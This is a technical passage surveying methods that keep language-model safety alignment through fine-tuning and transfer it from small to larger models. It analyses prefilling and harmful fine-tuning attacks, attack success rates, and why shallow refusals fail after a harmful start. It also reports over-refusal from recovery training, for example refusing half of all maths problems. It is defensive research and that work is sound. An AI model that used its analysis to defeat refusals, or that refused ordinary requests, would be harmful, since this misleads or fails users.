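Other defences change the model before release so that it resists fine-tuning by anyone, but they are weaker so far. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) compares three that perturb the model's embeddings, its weights or both during alignment. All three versions refused every harmful request at release. After fine-tuning on data that included harmful examples, the version that refused most often did so 50% of the time. The version with both perturbations refused only 20% of the time, but its text was the least harmful by a moderation score.

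The formula implies that the constraint can preserve only behavior a model already has. A developer could use it to keep a small aligned model's opening refusal through later fine-tuning, or to keep a strong model's refusal after a transfer, but neither use would give the strong model a deeper refusal than the one it received from the transfer.

### Harder tests

Protection was weaker in later tests with more harmful data. In *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained four newer models on a mix of 500 harmful examples and 4,500 ordinary ones. The table shows results for GSM8K, with attack success rates on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. PACT is their own method.

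| Model | ASR, ordinary | ASR, constrained | ASR, PACT | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, constrained | Accuracy, PACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.5% | 80.0% | 29.5% | 81.7% | 56.0% | 80.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.0% | 78.5% | 0.0% | 75.6% | 77.6% | 75.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 77.0% | 34.5% | 4.0% | 46.4% | 43.7% | 44.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 86.0% | 42.5% | 14.5% | 75.7% | 78.6% | 79.8% |

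The constraint kept Qwen from improving on the 56.6% it scored in maths before training. It did not reduce accuracy on Llama-3.1 or Gemma.

The length of training may explain some of the weaker protection. Three passes through 5,000 examples in batches of two take about 7,500 updates, while Qi and colleagues' training on harmful examples took at most 50. The constraint shrinks a token's weight but never sets it to zero, so small changes can add up. The attack success rate also depends on the benchmark, and was only 10.9% for the constrained Qwen model on StrongREJECT, another set of harmful requests.

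*Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* (2025) reports similar problems with Llama-3.2-1B. After training on harmful data alone, the constrained model gave safe answers to 35.8% of the HEx-PHI requests, compared with 4.9% after ordinary fine-tuning. When the data was mostly maths problems, with some harmful and some safe examples, the constrained model scored 8.0% on GSM8K, while most other methods scored 34% to 36%.

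### Constraining safety tokens or unsafe passages

PACT replaces the fixed positions with a fixed set of tokens. Wang and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answer harmful questions and ranked tokens by how much more probability it gave them than its base model did, averaged over all positions. The top 50 include "I", "cannot", "but" and "provide". Adding 5 to the logits of these tokens cut the base model's attack success rate from 33.5% to 0.5%, while doing the same to random tokens had almost no effect.

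During fine-tuning, PACT penalises divergence from the aligned model on these 50 tokens at every position and leaves the other tokens mostly unconstrained. But if the aligned model is only shallowly aligned, it may stop favouring a refusal once its context includes the start of a harmful training answer. Wang and colleagues therefore compute a second set of predictions with the user's request hidden, and blend the two sets. In an experiment with news classification, adding these predictions cut the attack success rate on HarmBench from 51.5% to 10.5%, the largest gain from any part of the method. Their tests use harmful requests but don't start the answer with harmful text, so they don't show whether the model can also recover partway through a harmful answer.

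The method in *Shape it Up!* decides passage by passage. A guard model reads each training answer as it unfolds and gives the text so far a safety score $V_t$ between 0 and 1. The loss is then

$$\sum_t\Big[-V_t\log\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})+(1-V_t)\,\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{aligned}})\Big],$$

so the model learns from safe passages and stays close to its aligned version in unsafe ones. The constant $\lambda$ sets the strength of that second part. After training on harmful data alone, 72.1% of answers on HEx-PHI were safe, about twice the share with Qi and colleagues' constraint. Discarding every training example that the guard model flagged gave 56.4%. The method depends on the guard model, but the loss needs no fixed assumption about where in an answer the harm begins.

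### Changing the training data

Liu and colleagues leave the loss unchanged and make the first tokens easier to predict, so that they produce smaller gradients. In one version, the training prompt ends with the first six tokens of the answer, so the model can copy them. In the other, both the prompt and the answer include a stock phrase such as "Let's solve this problem." The stock phrase worked better. With it, the share of safe answers in the three-token prefilling test was 62.4% after training on GSM8K and 56.7% after training on chat summaries. Both are higher than with the constraint, but still far below the original model's 90.3%. The stock phrase also lowered accuracy on GSM8K by about two points and increased training time by 2.6%.

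A provider can also use the opening to decide which examples to leave out. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GradShield*, a different team from the one behind CARE, define a safety score from the first token of the answer to a harmful request:

$$S=\mathrm{logit}(\text{I})-\mathrm{logit}(\text{Sure}).$$

For each training example, they take the dot product of the gradient of the example's loss and the gradient of $S$. A large positive value means a training step on this example would lower $S$ and so make "Sure" more likely relative to "I". They remove the examples with the highest values. A single harmful request is enough to compute $S$, and scoring the whole dataset takes about as long as one pass of fine-tuning. The provider needs to do this only if the model fails a safety test after ordinary fine-tuning.

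With 100 harmful examples among 1,000 chat summaries, filtering cut the attack success rate of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 98% to 1%, without hurting the summaries. For identity-shifting data, whose harm is hard to see in the text, it cut the rate from 75% to 1%, while filtering with Llama Guard left it at 53% and filtering with OpenAI's moderation tool left it at 29%. So an example's likely effect on the first token can reveal harm that its content doesn't. When 90% of the data were harmful, two rounds of filtering still left a rate of 25%. Hu and colleagues assume that the provider's safety test is reliable, which excludes backdoors.

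*Antibody* (2026) starts with an alignment stage designed to make the gradients of harmful examples small. Fine-tuning then keeps all the examples but gives harmful ones less weight in each update.

In *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) first tried leaving the first five tokens of every answer out of the loss. This made the model somewhat safer but worse at its task. They also found that later tokens shifted towards those of an unsafe model, so guarding the first tokens is not always enough.

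Their own method, TOSS, can exclude a token at any position from the loss. They train one copy of the model on harmful data and another on useful data, then score each token by how much more likely it is under the harmful copy than the useful one. They exclude the 10% of tokens with the highest scores. On HEx-PHI, GPT-4o preferred the resulting Llama-3-8B model's answers to those of an ordinarily fine-tuned model 87.5% of the time, compared with 68.8% for a method that discards whole examples. These are relative scores, so they don't show how often the model still gave harmful answers.

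Li and colleagues reused the token selection on other models with the same tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Fine-tuned on the tokens chosen for the 8-billion-parameter model, the 1- and 3-billion-parameter Llama-3.2 models won 69.9% and 66.9% of the HEx-PHI comparisons. These experiments transferred a cleaned dataset, not a model's alignment, from a larger model to smaller ones.

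## Training a strong model on a small model's implicit reward

The first of the five transfer methods uses the small model's alignment as a reward for training the strong model. Zhu and colleagues call their version Weak-to-Strong Preference Optimization (WSPO).

### From a reward to a squared error

To keep the two models apart, write $p$ for the small model's probabilities and $\pi$ for the strong model's. The small model's implicit reward is $\beta\log\,(p_{\mathrm{aligned}}/p_{\mathrm{ref}})$. Put this into the usual RLHF problem, with the strong model's own reference $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ and a constant $\lambda$ as the price of straying from it. The exact solution is then

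$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{p_{\mathrm{aligned}}(y\mid x)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\gamma},\qquad \gamma=\frac{\lambda}{\beta}.$$

If alignment made an answer twice as likely in the small model, then before normalization by $Z(x)$, the answer also becomes twice as likely in the strong model with $\gamma=1$, and $2^{10}$, or about a thousand, times as likely with $\gamma=0.1$, the value Zhu and colleagues used for dialogue. Smaller values of $\gamma$ amplify the change.

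WSPO doesn't run reinforcement learning to reach this target. It takes logarithms and fits the strong model to the target directly, by minimising a squared error over a set of prompts and answers:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\left(\gamma\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}-\log\frac{p_{\mathrm{aligned}}(y\mid x)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{2}\right].$$

This loss leaves out $Z(x)$, which doesn't cancel as it does in DPO because the loss takes one answer at a time. As a result, the strong model can't always reach the target. Suppose alignment raised the small model's probability of refusing some request from 10% to 99%, and the strong model already refuses it 30% of the time. With $\gamma=1$, the target is for the strong model to refuse 9.9 times as often, which would be a probability of 297%. The error is harmless in this case, since it only pushes refusals towards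 certainty.

The target includes the strong model's own reference, so it leaves the strong model unchanged wherever the small model's ratio is 1. In the ideal solution, a small model with shallow safety alignment therefore wouldn't reduce a strong model's existing ability to recover from a harmful start, but it wouldn't improve it either. Amplifying the ratio doesn't help where it is 1, because 1 raised to the tenth power is still 1, but it could turn a weak tendency to recover into a strong one.

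### Helpfulness scores, and a failed replication

Zhu and colleagues tested WSPO on summary length, Anthropic's dialogue data and general instruction following. One of the instruction-following benchmarks was Arena-Hard, in which a judge compares a model's answers to difficult user requests with those of a fixed opponent. WSPO raised Qwen2-7B-Instruct's win rate on it from 39.70% to 49.60%. They also report a length-corrected win rate of 47.04% on AlpacaEval 2 and a score of 7.33 on MT-Bench. They describe an amplification effect, in which the aligned behaviour is stronger in the strong model than in the small one.

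None of these three benchmarks measures refusals or starts the model's answer with harmful text. The dialogue data are closer to safety because they include choices between more and less harmful answers, but a model can satisfy such a preference with its opening words. The summary task is relevant because a model controls the length of its summary by choosing where to end it, so a preference about length affects the last token. But every summary in the training data has an ending, while very few training answers contain a harmful start.

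WSPO is also a form of fine-tuning, and Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals. WSPO could therefore have weakened the safety training that Qwen2-7B-Instruct already had. Safety could have improved, stayed the same or got worse while the model gained ten points on Arena-Hard.

The gain in helpfulness is in some doubt. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2026) ran WSPO as a baseline, with aligned 3-billion-parameter models as the source, and both strong models got worse on Arena-Hard. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's win rate fell from 40.1% to 33.7%, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct's fell from 25.2% to 16.9%. The models differ from those Zhu and colleagues used, but Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct started from almost the same score as theirs.

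One possible reason is the choice of $\gamma$. The size of the small model's log-ratios depends on the $\beta$ used to train it, which can't be determined from the weights before and after alignment. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026) found that the best value of a constant with the same role as $\gamma$ in a related method differed between pairs of models. A value that suits one small model could therefore be far too weak or too strong for another.

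*MACPO* (2024) uses a reward model to score weak-to-strong alignment for both harmlessness and helpfulness. But its method doesn't use the implicit reward, and scores for finished answers can't show how a model would continue a harmful answer that had already begun. We therefore have to work out from the formulas whether WSPO transfers the depth of safety alignment.

### Equal totals, different depths

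This example compares two small models that have learned to avoid the same four-token harmful answer. In the shallow model, alignment changed only the first token's probability. In the deep model, it lowered the probability of each token by the same factor. For the last row of the table, suppose that after the first harmful token, both reference models give the second harmful token a probability of 99% and a refusal 1%. In the deep model, alignment moves probability from the second harmful token to the refusal, and the rest of the refusal stays as predictable as before.

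| | Shallow small model | Deep small model |
|---|---|---|
| log-ratio of each token | −6, 0, 0, 0 | −1.5, −1.5, −1.5, −1.5 |
| running total | −6, −6, −6, −6 | −1.5, −3, −4.5, −6 |
| total for the whole harmful answer | −6 | −6 |
| total for the first harmful token followed by a refusal | −6 | +2.9 |

Both models make the whole answer about 400 times less likely. If an attacker supplies the first token, the deep model still makes the remaining three about 90 times less likely ($e^{4.5}$), while the shallow model leaves their probability unchanged. The WSPO loss is defined over whole answers, so it contains only the total of −6, and the two small models would train the strong model in exactly the same way on this answer.

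The gradient shows what the strong model would learn instead. Let $S$ be the strong model's total log-ratio for the answer and $R$ the small model's. A training step moves the weights along

$$-2\gamma\,(\gamma S-R)\sum_t\nabla\log\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}).$$

A single number, the error in the total, multiplies the gradient of every token. At the start $S$ is 0 and $R$ is −6, so the step pushes all four tokens down. Lyu and colleagues' argument implies that the push on a token's logit is proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is here the strong model's probability for that token. If the strong model gives the first harmful token a probability of 0.2 and each later one 0.9, the first gets eight times as much push as each of the others (0.8 against 0.1). The strong model could therefore turn out shallow even if the small one was deep. The later tokens still get some push, even if the small model is shallow.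 With a loss on totals, the strong model's depth therefore depends mostly on its own predictions and only loosely on the small model's depth.

A developer could apply the same squared error to every prefix of the answer. The running totals in the table differ from the first token on, so this version tells the two small models apart. Applying it to single tokens does the same more directly, because each token then has its own target:

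$$\sum_t\left(\gamma\log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}-\log\frac{p_{\mathrm{aligned}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}\right)^{2}.$$

If the small model's safety alignment is deep, this per-token loss would teach the strong model to suppress later harmful tokens too. If the alignment is shallow, the targets for later tokens are zero, so the loss keeps the strong model at its reference on those tokens. The loss on totals at least gives a small training signal there, so a developer who knows that the small model's alignment is shallow might prefer it.

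Totals are also more practical because each model can compute a text's probability with its own tokenizer, whereas comparing single tokens requires both models to split text the same way or a mapping between their vocabularies. Fitting single tokens also means fitting their noise. *Se-DPO* found that during DPO training, a token's implicit reward fluctuated more where the reference model was less certain of the next token, with a rank correlation of 0.86. This noise may be less of a problem deep inside a harmful answer, where a base model tends to be fairly confident about what comes next.

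A small model's token rewards can also be used to select which tokens a larger model trains on. *Selective Preference Optimization via Token-Level Reward Function Estimation* (2024) does this to train on only the key tokens of each answer. If the small model's safety alignment is shallow, its largest rewards on harmful requests are on the first tokens of the answer, so the larger model's safety training would probably concentrate there too.

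### The training answers leave out harmful starts

The last row of the table shows that a loss on totals can still distinguish a deep model from a shallow one. On a text that begins harmfully and then turns into a refusal, the shallow model's total is −6 and the deep model's is +2.9. A model's probabilities for all complete answers determine its probability for every next token, so if WSPO matched the totals on every possible answer, it would preserve all of the small model's depth. The choice of training answers therefore matters at least as much as the choice between totals and tokens.

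Preferred answers from a preference dataset are a poor choice for this purpose. The preferred answer to a harmful request is normally a refusal from its first word, so the loss compares the two models only on that refusal and doesn't measure what the small model would do after a harmful start. A deeply aligned small model and a shallowly aligned one could have nearly identical log-ratios on every such answer. In that case, no version of the loss, whether over totals, prefixes or single tokens, could transfer the difference between them.

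Adding rejected answers partly fills the gap. Some of them are harmful, so the loss now includes the small model's log-ratios for harmful tokens. With a loss on single tokens, the strong model would learn to make late harmful tokens less likely if the small model does. But Kumar and colleagues showed that suppressing one harmful wording isn't the same as recovery. Recovery depends mainly on the probability of a refusal, and a finished harmful answer contains no refusal, so training on it can't transfer a change in that probability.

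The missing texts are recovery examples. Squared error is convenient here because, if the data contain both a refusal and a harmful continuation of the same harmful start, the terms for the start cancel in the difference between the two targets. The remaining difference is how much higher the small model's implicit reward is for refusing than for continuing at that point, which is what a prefilling test depends on.

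Safety experiments on distillation support the view that the choice of texts matters. Shang and colleagues compared two ways of distilling a safety-pretrained model into a student of the same size. Training on openings the student wrote gave more robust safety than training on the teacher's answers. The second method could leave the student less robust than ordinary safety training would. Their student matches the teacher's probabilities rather than its log-ratios, so this is only indirect evidence about WSPO.

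### Rewarding the strong model's own tokens

In Direct-OPD, Feng and colleagues train the strong model on answers it generates itself. The small model's log-ratio for each possible next token serves as an immediate reward for that token, and a KL penalty keeps the strong model near its starting point. The ideal solution is the same as WSPO's target, but in practice the reward for each token includes only its own log-ratio, not those of later tokens. This should matter little for refusals, because the log-ratio of a refusal's first word already reflects how much the small model's training favored what comes after it.

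The method was tested on competition maths. The small model, a distilled DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 51.3% on the AIME 2024 problems after reinforcement learning. The 7-billion-parameter version scored 56.7% without reinforcement learning. Training the larger model to imitate the trained small model lowered its score to about 50%, while training it on the small model's log-ratios raised its score to 63.1%. Qwen3-4B improved from 72.5% to 77.6%. The transfer took about four hours on eight GPUs, compared with roughly 320 hours on 32 GPUs for running reinforcement learning directly on the 7-billion-parameter model.

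These results support WSPO's basic idea, that what training changed in a small model can improve an already stronger model, better than WSPO's own mixed results do. In maths, though, the reward signal is spread over long answers, and nobody supplies the model with a bad opening.

In one of their experiments, they computed rewards only for the first 2,000 tokens of each answer, then checked whether later behaviour had also changed. At each position in 64 long answers, they measured whether the trained model's likely next tokens were ones that reinforcement learning had made more likely in the small model. The trained model kept shifting in that direction well past token 2,000, in answers of about 16,000 tokens. Teaching a model to recover near the start of an answer might likewise help it to recover later on. But the maths result is weak evidence for this, because habits of reasoning recur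 throughout a solution, while a refusal happens once.

Training on the first 6,000 tokens shifted the model further but gave lower accuracy, 45.6% against 48.8%. Feng and colleagues suggest that the strong model's text late in an answer is unlike anything the small models would write, so their log-ratios there are large but unreliable. The same could happen with harmful starts. If the small model learned to recover from text in its own style, its log-ratios after a long harmful passage written by a stronger model might be mostly noise.

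*EOPSA* (2026) describes a related failure in safety training. The teacher is the same reasoning model as the student, but with refusal guidelines added to its prompt, and its guidance on late tokens collapses when the preceding text is unaligned. One would expect this from a teacher whose own safety alignment is shallow, and a small model with deep alignment might do better.

Judging by its formulas, two features of Direct-OPD would make recovery harder to pass on. The first, which also arises in reinforcement learning on a single model, is that once the strong model refuses from the first word, it has no harmful starts of its own to learn from. A strong model with no safety training would write many of them early in training, and a deeply aligned small model could then reward it for stopping. But the same rewards also teach it to refuse at the opening, so it would write fewer and fewer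 harmful starts as it learned. Inserting them, as RECAP does, would avoid this.

The other feature is that, to save computation, Direct-OPD considers only the tokens that the strong model finds most likely at each position. Fifty tokens into a harmful answer, these may all continue the answer, and the first word of a refusal may be too unlikely to be included. Suppose that the listed tokens hold 99.9% of the probability, and that the small model's training made each of them ten times less likely in favour of refusing. Each then gets the same reward of −2.3. The method computes its gradient from the listed tokens alone, and penalising them all equally has almost no effect because their probabilities must add up to nearly one. The resulting gradient is about a thousandth of what it would be if the tokens' rewards differed by 2.3. A developer could fix this by always adding a few refusal words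 to the list.

In *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) take the difference between a small model's logits before and after training and add it to the logits of a frozen copy of the strong model. They then train the strong model to match the resulting probabilities on its own answers. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on maths averaged 48.8% on four sets of competition problems, while the 8-billion-parameter model averaged 17.0% before this training. Training the larger model to imitate the small one raised its average to 46.5%, and their method raised it to 51.8%. On code, their method improved the larger model from 57.6% to 60.9%, just short of the small model's 61.5%.

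The combined teacher gives a target for every possible next token, including the first word of a refusal. If a deeply aligned small model recovers after a harmful start, the target should favour recovery there. But in practice Yu and colleagues also compare only likely tokens, and they trained on maths and code, so the two obstacles to recovery would probably apply here.

### Letting the small models write the training answers

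*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* goes the other way and has the small model write the answers. It doesn't simply sample from the aligned small model. At each step, it scores every plausible next token $v$ by

$$\log p_{\mathrm{aligned}}(v)-(1-\alpha)\log p_{\mathrm{ref}}(v),$$

where $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\alpha=1$, this is ordinary writing by the aligned model. Smaller values favour tokens that alignment made more likely, so the finished answer has a higher implicit reward. Tokens far less likely than the aligned model's first choice are excluded, since their log-ratios can be large for no good reason.

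The strong model first learns to imitate these answers. It then writes its own answers to the same prompts, and DPO trains it to prefer the small models' answers to its own. The experiments used general instruction data. The table gives the average of four win rates, two on AlpacaEval 2 and two on Arena-Hard:

| Training of the strong model | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
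| none | 35.2% | 26.5% |
| imitating ordinary answers from the aligned small model | 35.9% | 27.2% |
| WSPO | 25.6% | 18.1% |
| imitating the contrastive answers | 48.0% | 36.7% |
| imitation followed by DPO | 52.7% | 41.6% |

Most of the gain comes from the better answers. Values of $\alpha$ between 0.3 and 0.5 worked best. The transfer helped more when the small model was closer in size to the strong one. Scores on knowledge, reasoning and maths tests stayed within one point of the original models', whereas WSPO lowered GSM8K scores by 3.4 points for Qwen2.5 and by 2.1 points for Llama-3.

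The strong model is trained only on finished answers, never on the log-ratios. An aligned small model refuses harmful requests from the first word whether its safety is deep or shallow, and the contrastive score would only make this refusal firmer. After imitating such refusals, the strong model would tend to refuse as well, so the second stage would compare one refusal with another, and neither stage would include an answer with a harmful start. Xie and colleagues in effect tested the result when they trained a Llama-3 model on extra refusals alone, and 82.7% of prefilling attacks on it still succeeded. So even if the small model's safety is deep, this method would probably transfer only an opening refusal.

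A small change would make it suitable. The developer could place a harmful start in the answer, let the two small models continue from there, and train the strong model on the continuation only. A deeply aligned small model would then write recovery examples automatically, while a shallowly aligned one would write harmful answers that a judge would have to filter out. These examples might be better than fixed refusals, because the small model would keep answering when a request with the same kind of opening was alarming but harmless, and the strong model would also learn when not to break off.

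### Predictions for the three remedies

The following argument is based on the loss and on results from single models. It assumes that the developer fits the strong model well and that the data include whatever texts the remedy requires.

Recovery training is the most promising of the three because it changes the probabilities of ordinary words, to which any strong model also assigns probabilities. The developer still has to choose a reference model, and the small chat model just before recovery training is a cleaner choice than the raw base model. The small chat model refuses direct requests both before and after recovery training, so the reward on the opening tokens is close to zero, and nearly all of the reward concerns what happens after a harmful start. With this reference, even a loss computed on each response's total reward would mostly transfer the deeper alignment. The strong model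 would need to learn to refuse at the opening separately, because this reward wouldn't teach it to.

In Qi and colleagues' experiments, recovery training cut the attack success rate of Llama-2-7B-Chat from 57.0% to 4.5% when responses started with 40 harmful tokens. If one treats these rates as probabilities and all safe continuations as a single outcome, training multiplied the odds of a safe continuation by roughly 28. For a strong model that continues 80% of such harmful starts, the same shift would cut the attack success rate to about 12% with $\gamma=1$. With $\gamma=0.5$, the factor of 28 is squared and the rate would fall to about 0.5%. Because the method transfers the change in odds rather than the final attack success rate, a strong model that is initially more inclined than the small one to continue harmful text ends up less safe unless the developer amplifies the change.

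Amplification would make unwanted refusals worse too. Xue and colleagues' recovery training raised the share of GSM8K problems that Llama-2-7B-Chat refused from 0.2% to 51.2%. A strong model that started at 0.2% would refuse about half of them with $\gamma=1$, and 99.8% with $\gamma=0.5$. The small model should therefore be tested on harmless requests before the transfer, and the training data should include such requests so that the strong model also learns where the small one does not refuse.

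This method works poorly with reset tokens, because a newly added reset token has no meaningful probability before training. The probability might be one in a billion or one in a trillion, depending on how the developer initialised the token. The log-ratio differs by 6.9 between these two cases, although the trained models behave identically. If the loss uses the total log-ratio, this arbitrary term could outweigh the terms for all the other tokens in the answer. The strong model's starting probability for the token is just as arbitrary, and if its vocabulary lacks the token, the target doesn't exist.

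Zhang, Chi and colleagues trained their reset models in two stages, which offers a way around this. After supervised training, the small model had learned the reset token but hardly ever used it, and DPO then produced nearly all of the improvement in safety. The log-ratio between these two stages is meaningful because both models have learned the token's function. A developer could therefore add the token to the strong model, run the supervised stage on it directly, since that takes little compute, and use the small model's implicit reward to replace only the DPO stage. The training answers would have to contain resets after harmful text, and the serving software would still have to delete the discarded part.

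Constraining the first tokens during fine-tuning is part of a training procedure, so there is no separate behaviour to transfer. If a developer fine-tunes the small model under this constraint and uses the aligned model from before that fine-tuning as the reference, the implicit reward is near zero on the first tokens. Training on that reward leaves the strong model's opening roughly unchanged, which does not help if the strong model does not already refuse. If the reference is the base model instead, the reward includes the refusal that the constraint preserved, but that refusal is as shallow as it was before fine-tuning.

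The constraint can still be useful if the developer applies it again to the strong model. If the strong model already refuses harmful requests, the constraint could protect that refusal while WSPO trains the model on ordinary preference data. If it doesn't yet refuse, the constraint would preserve its compliant opening and block the refusal that the transfer was meant to teach. In that case, the developer should transfer the refusal first and add the constraint only in later fine-tuning.

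## Adding a small model's logit shift while a large model writes

WSPO builds a small model's alignment into the strong model's weights. A developer can also leave those weights unchanged and correct the strong model's predictions while it writes. Mitchell and colleagues call this emulated fine-tuning, and Liu, Han and colleagues call it proxy-tuning in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy* (2024), but the arithmetic is the same. Liu and Han's team is not the one behind LookAhead Tuning.

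At every step, the software runs three models on the text so far: the strong model, the small aligned model, and the small model from before alignment. It gives each possible next token $v$ the score

$$\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(v\mid x,y_{<t})+\log p_{\mathrm{aligned}}(v\mid x,y_{<t})-\log p_{\mathrm{ref}}(v\mid x,y_{<t}),$$

and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The last two terms are the logit shift. With the Llama-2 family, for example, the software adds whatever chat training changed in the 7-billion-parameter model to the predictions of the 70-billion-parameter base model.

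In terms of probabilities, the score is $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\times p_{\mathrm{aligned}}/p_{\mathrm{ref}}$. This equals $p_{\mathrm{aligned}}\times \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}/p_{\mathrm{ref}}$, the small aligned model's probability times the ratio of the two unaligned models' probabilities. The second form makes it easier to see what can go wrong after a harmful start.

### What the token-by-token version leaves out

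The ideal version of this method applies the ratio to whole answers and has the same target as WSPO with $\gamma=1$. Computing that target's normalizing constant $Z(x)$ requires summing over every possible answer, so Mitchell and colleagues rescale the probabilities at each token instead.

This drops one factor. Under the whole-answer target, the probability of the next token $v$ is proportional to

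$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(v\mid x,y_{<t})\;\frac{p_{\mathrm{aligned}}(v\mid x,y_{<t})}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(v\mid x,y_{<t})}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\left[\prod_{s>t}\frac{p_{\mathrm{aligned}}(y_s\mid x,y_{<s})}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_s\mid x,y_{<s})}\right].$$

The expectation averages over the strong model's possible continuations after $v$, and it is small if the small model's alignment made most of those continuations less likely. The token-by-token version replaces it with 1 for every $v$.

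The approximation is exact if the strong model's predictions match the small model's predictions before alignment, because the average of $p_{\mathrm{aligned}}/p_{\mathrm{ref}}$ under $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is always 1. It gets worse as their predictions diverge, which is also when the shift becomes unreliable.

### Safety results so far

The best-known safety result comes from ToxiGen, a benchmark that prompts a model with lists of hateful statements it should not continue. Without the shift, the Llama-2 base models wrote toxic text for 70.4% of the prompts at 13 billion parameters and 67.4% at 70 billion. When Liu and colleagues added the shift from Llama-2-7B-Chat, the rates fell to 0.1% and 0.0%, about the same as those of Meta's chat models of the same sizes.

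A ToxiGen prompt partly resembles a harmful start, because a base model would normally continue its list of hateful statements. The shift overcame that tendency almost every time. But the hateful text is part of the prompt, so the small chat model can refuse from its first word, as it does for most harmful requests. In the paper's example, the shifted 13-billion-parameter model opens with "I cannot agree with".

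Qi and colleagues found shallow alignment in the same small pair used in this experiment. Llama-2-7B-Chat failed 57.0% of their tests when its response was prefilled with 40 harmful tokens. Its shift would therefore probably leave a 70-billion-parameter base model nearly unprotected after that many harmful tokens. This is an inference from measurements on the small model, because the ToxiGen scores don't measure protection after a harmful prefill.

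Mitchell and colleagues used the shift to trade helpfulness against harmlessness. They trained two copies of Llama-2-7B with DPO, one on helpfulness preferences and one on harmlessness preferences, and added a weighted average of the two shifts to a base model's logits. Changing the weight moved the model smoothly between the two goals without retraining. The same average gave a better trade-off when added to the 70-billion-parameter base model than to the 7-billion-parameter one. GPT-4 judged complete answers to ordinary dialogue prompts, so this experiment didn't involve harmful starts either.

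A more recent test had less impressive results. *ALIGNBEAM* (Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) used proxy-tuning as a baseline on Qwen3-8B-Base. Proxy-tuning raised the share of answers that the benchmarks' own judges considered safe from 55.2% to 68.2% on Sorry-Bench and from 81.0% to 92.0% on JailbreakBench. On four other sets of harmful requests, the share rose by less than five points. One of these, AdvBench, had little room for improvement because the base model already scored 95.6%. But on WildJailbreak, which hides the request in several sentences of framing, the share rose only from 27.6% to 29.4%. Refusals of harmless requests on XSTest increased by 11.3 points.

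Their own method, which averages the small model's predictions into the opening of the answer, gained 25.8 points on requests that come with a supporting context, against 4.9 for proxy-tuning. They attribute the difference to proxy-tuning subtracting a fixed unsafe direction at each token, but the software recomputes the shift from the text so far. A simpler explanation is that an equal average of two probabilities can't fall below half of the small model's, whereas a product, as in proxy-tuning, can become arbitrarily small.

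### A worked example after a harmful start

If an attacker supplies the beginning of a harmful answer, the next token can continue that answer, begin a refusal, or do neither. The table gives invented probabilities of these three outcomes for a deeply aligned small model and two unaligned strong models.

| | Continue | Refuse | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| small model before alignment | 0.9 | 0.001 | 0.099 |
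| small model after deep alignment | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.03 |
| ratio between them | 0.022 | 950 | 0.30 |
| strong model A | 0.9 | 0.001 | 0.099 |
| strong model A with the shift | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.03 |
| strong model B | 0.95 | 0.000001 | 0.05 |
| strong model B with the shift | 0.57 | 0.026 | 0.41 |

Strong model A makes the same predictions as the small unaligned model, so adding the shift gives it the small aligned model's predictions, and it refuses with probability 0.95. Strong model B has only a one-in-a-million probability of refusing before the shift. The shift multiplies that by 950, but the result is still far below the probability of continuing, so once the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1, the model refuses less than 3% of the time.

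With a shallowly aligned small model, all three ratios would be close to 1, and neither strong model would change.

The shift can transfer deep safety token by token, but a strong model that is confident in continuing can outweigh it. In this example, the shift raises the log-odds of refusing over continuing by about 10.7. Strong model B starts at −13.8 and ends at −3.1, so it still favors continuing. For refusal to become as likely as continuing, the model would need to give refusal a probability of about one in 45,000 before the shift.

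The shift fails because strong model B gives refusal a probability a thousand times lower than the small model did before alignment. The ratio for any token can't exceed one divided by the small model's probability for that token before alignment, which caps it at 1,000 here. If the small model had also given refusal a probability of one in a million before alignment, its ratio would have been 950,000 and strong model B would have refused about 95% of the time, so confidence alone doesn't cause the problem.

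Liu and colleagues found evidence that a shift can make tokens likely even when both unaligned models give them very low probability. They fine-tuned a small model on maths solutions that put four hash signs before the final answer, a format Llama-2 would hardly ever produce by itself. With that model's shift, the 13- and 70-billion-parameter base models used the format in more than 99.7% of their answers. A shift could produce a refusal in the middle of a harmful answer in the same way. That could be harder, though, because a larger model usually predicts text better and may give a higher probability than a small one to completing a half-finished sentence. If so, recovery examples in which the refusal begins after a complete sentence might produce a shift that transfers more easily than examples that break off mid-sentence. Testing this would require only the three models' probabilities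 on a set of harmful starts.

### Repeated chances, and how the software picks a token

The 2.6% chance of refusing applies to a single token. If the same probabilities held at every later position and the software sampled each token from them, strong model B would break off half of its harmful answers within 27 tokens and about 92% within 100. The attacker would still receive some harmful text, but often not the complete answer.

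These later chances to refuse disappear if the software always takes the most likely token (greedy decoding), as Liu and colleagues did in their experiments. If the shift then falls slightly short of making refusal the most likely choice at each position, the model never refuses.

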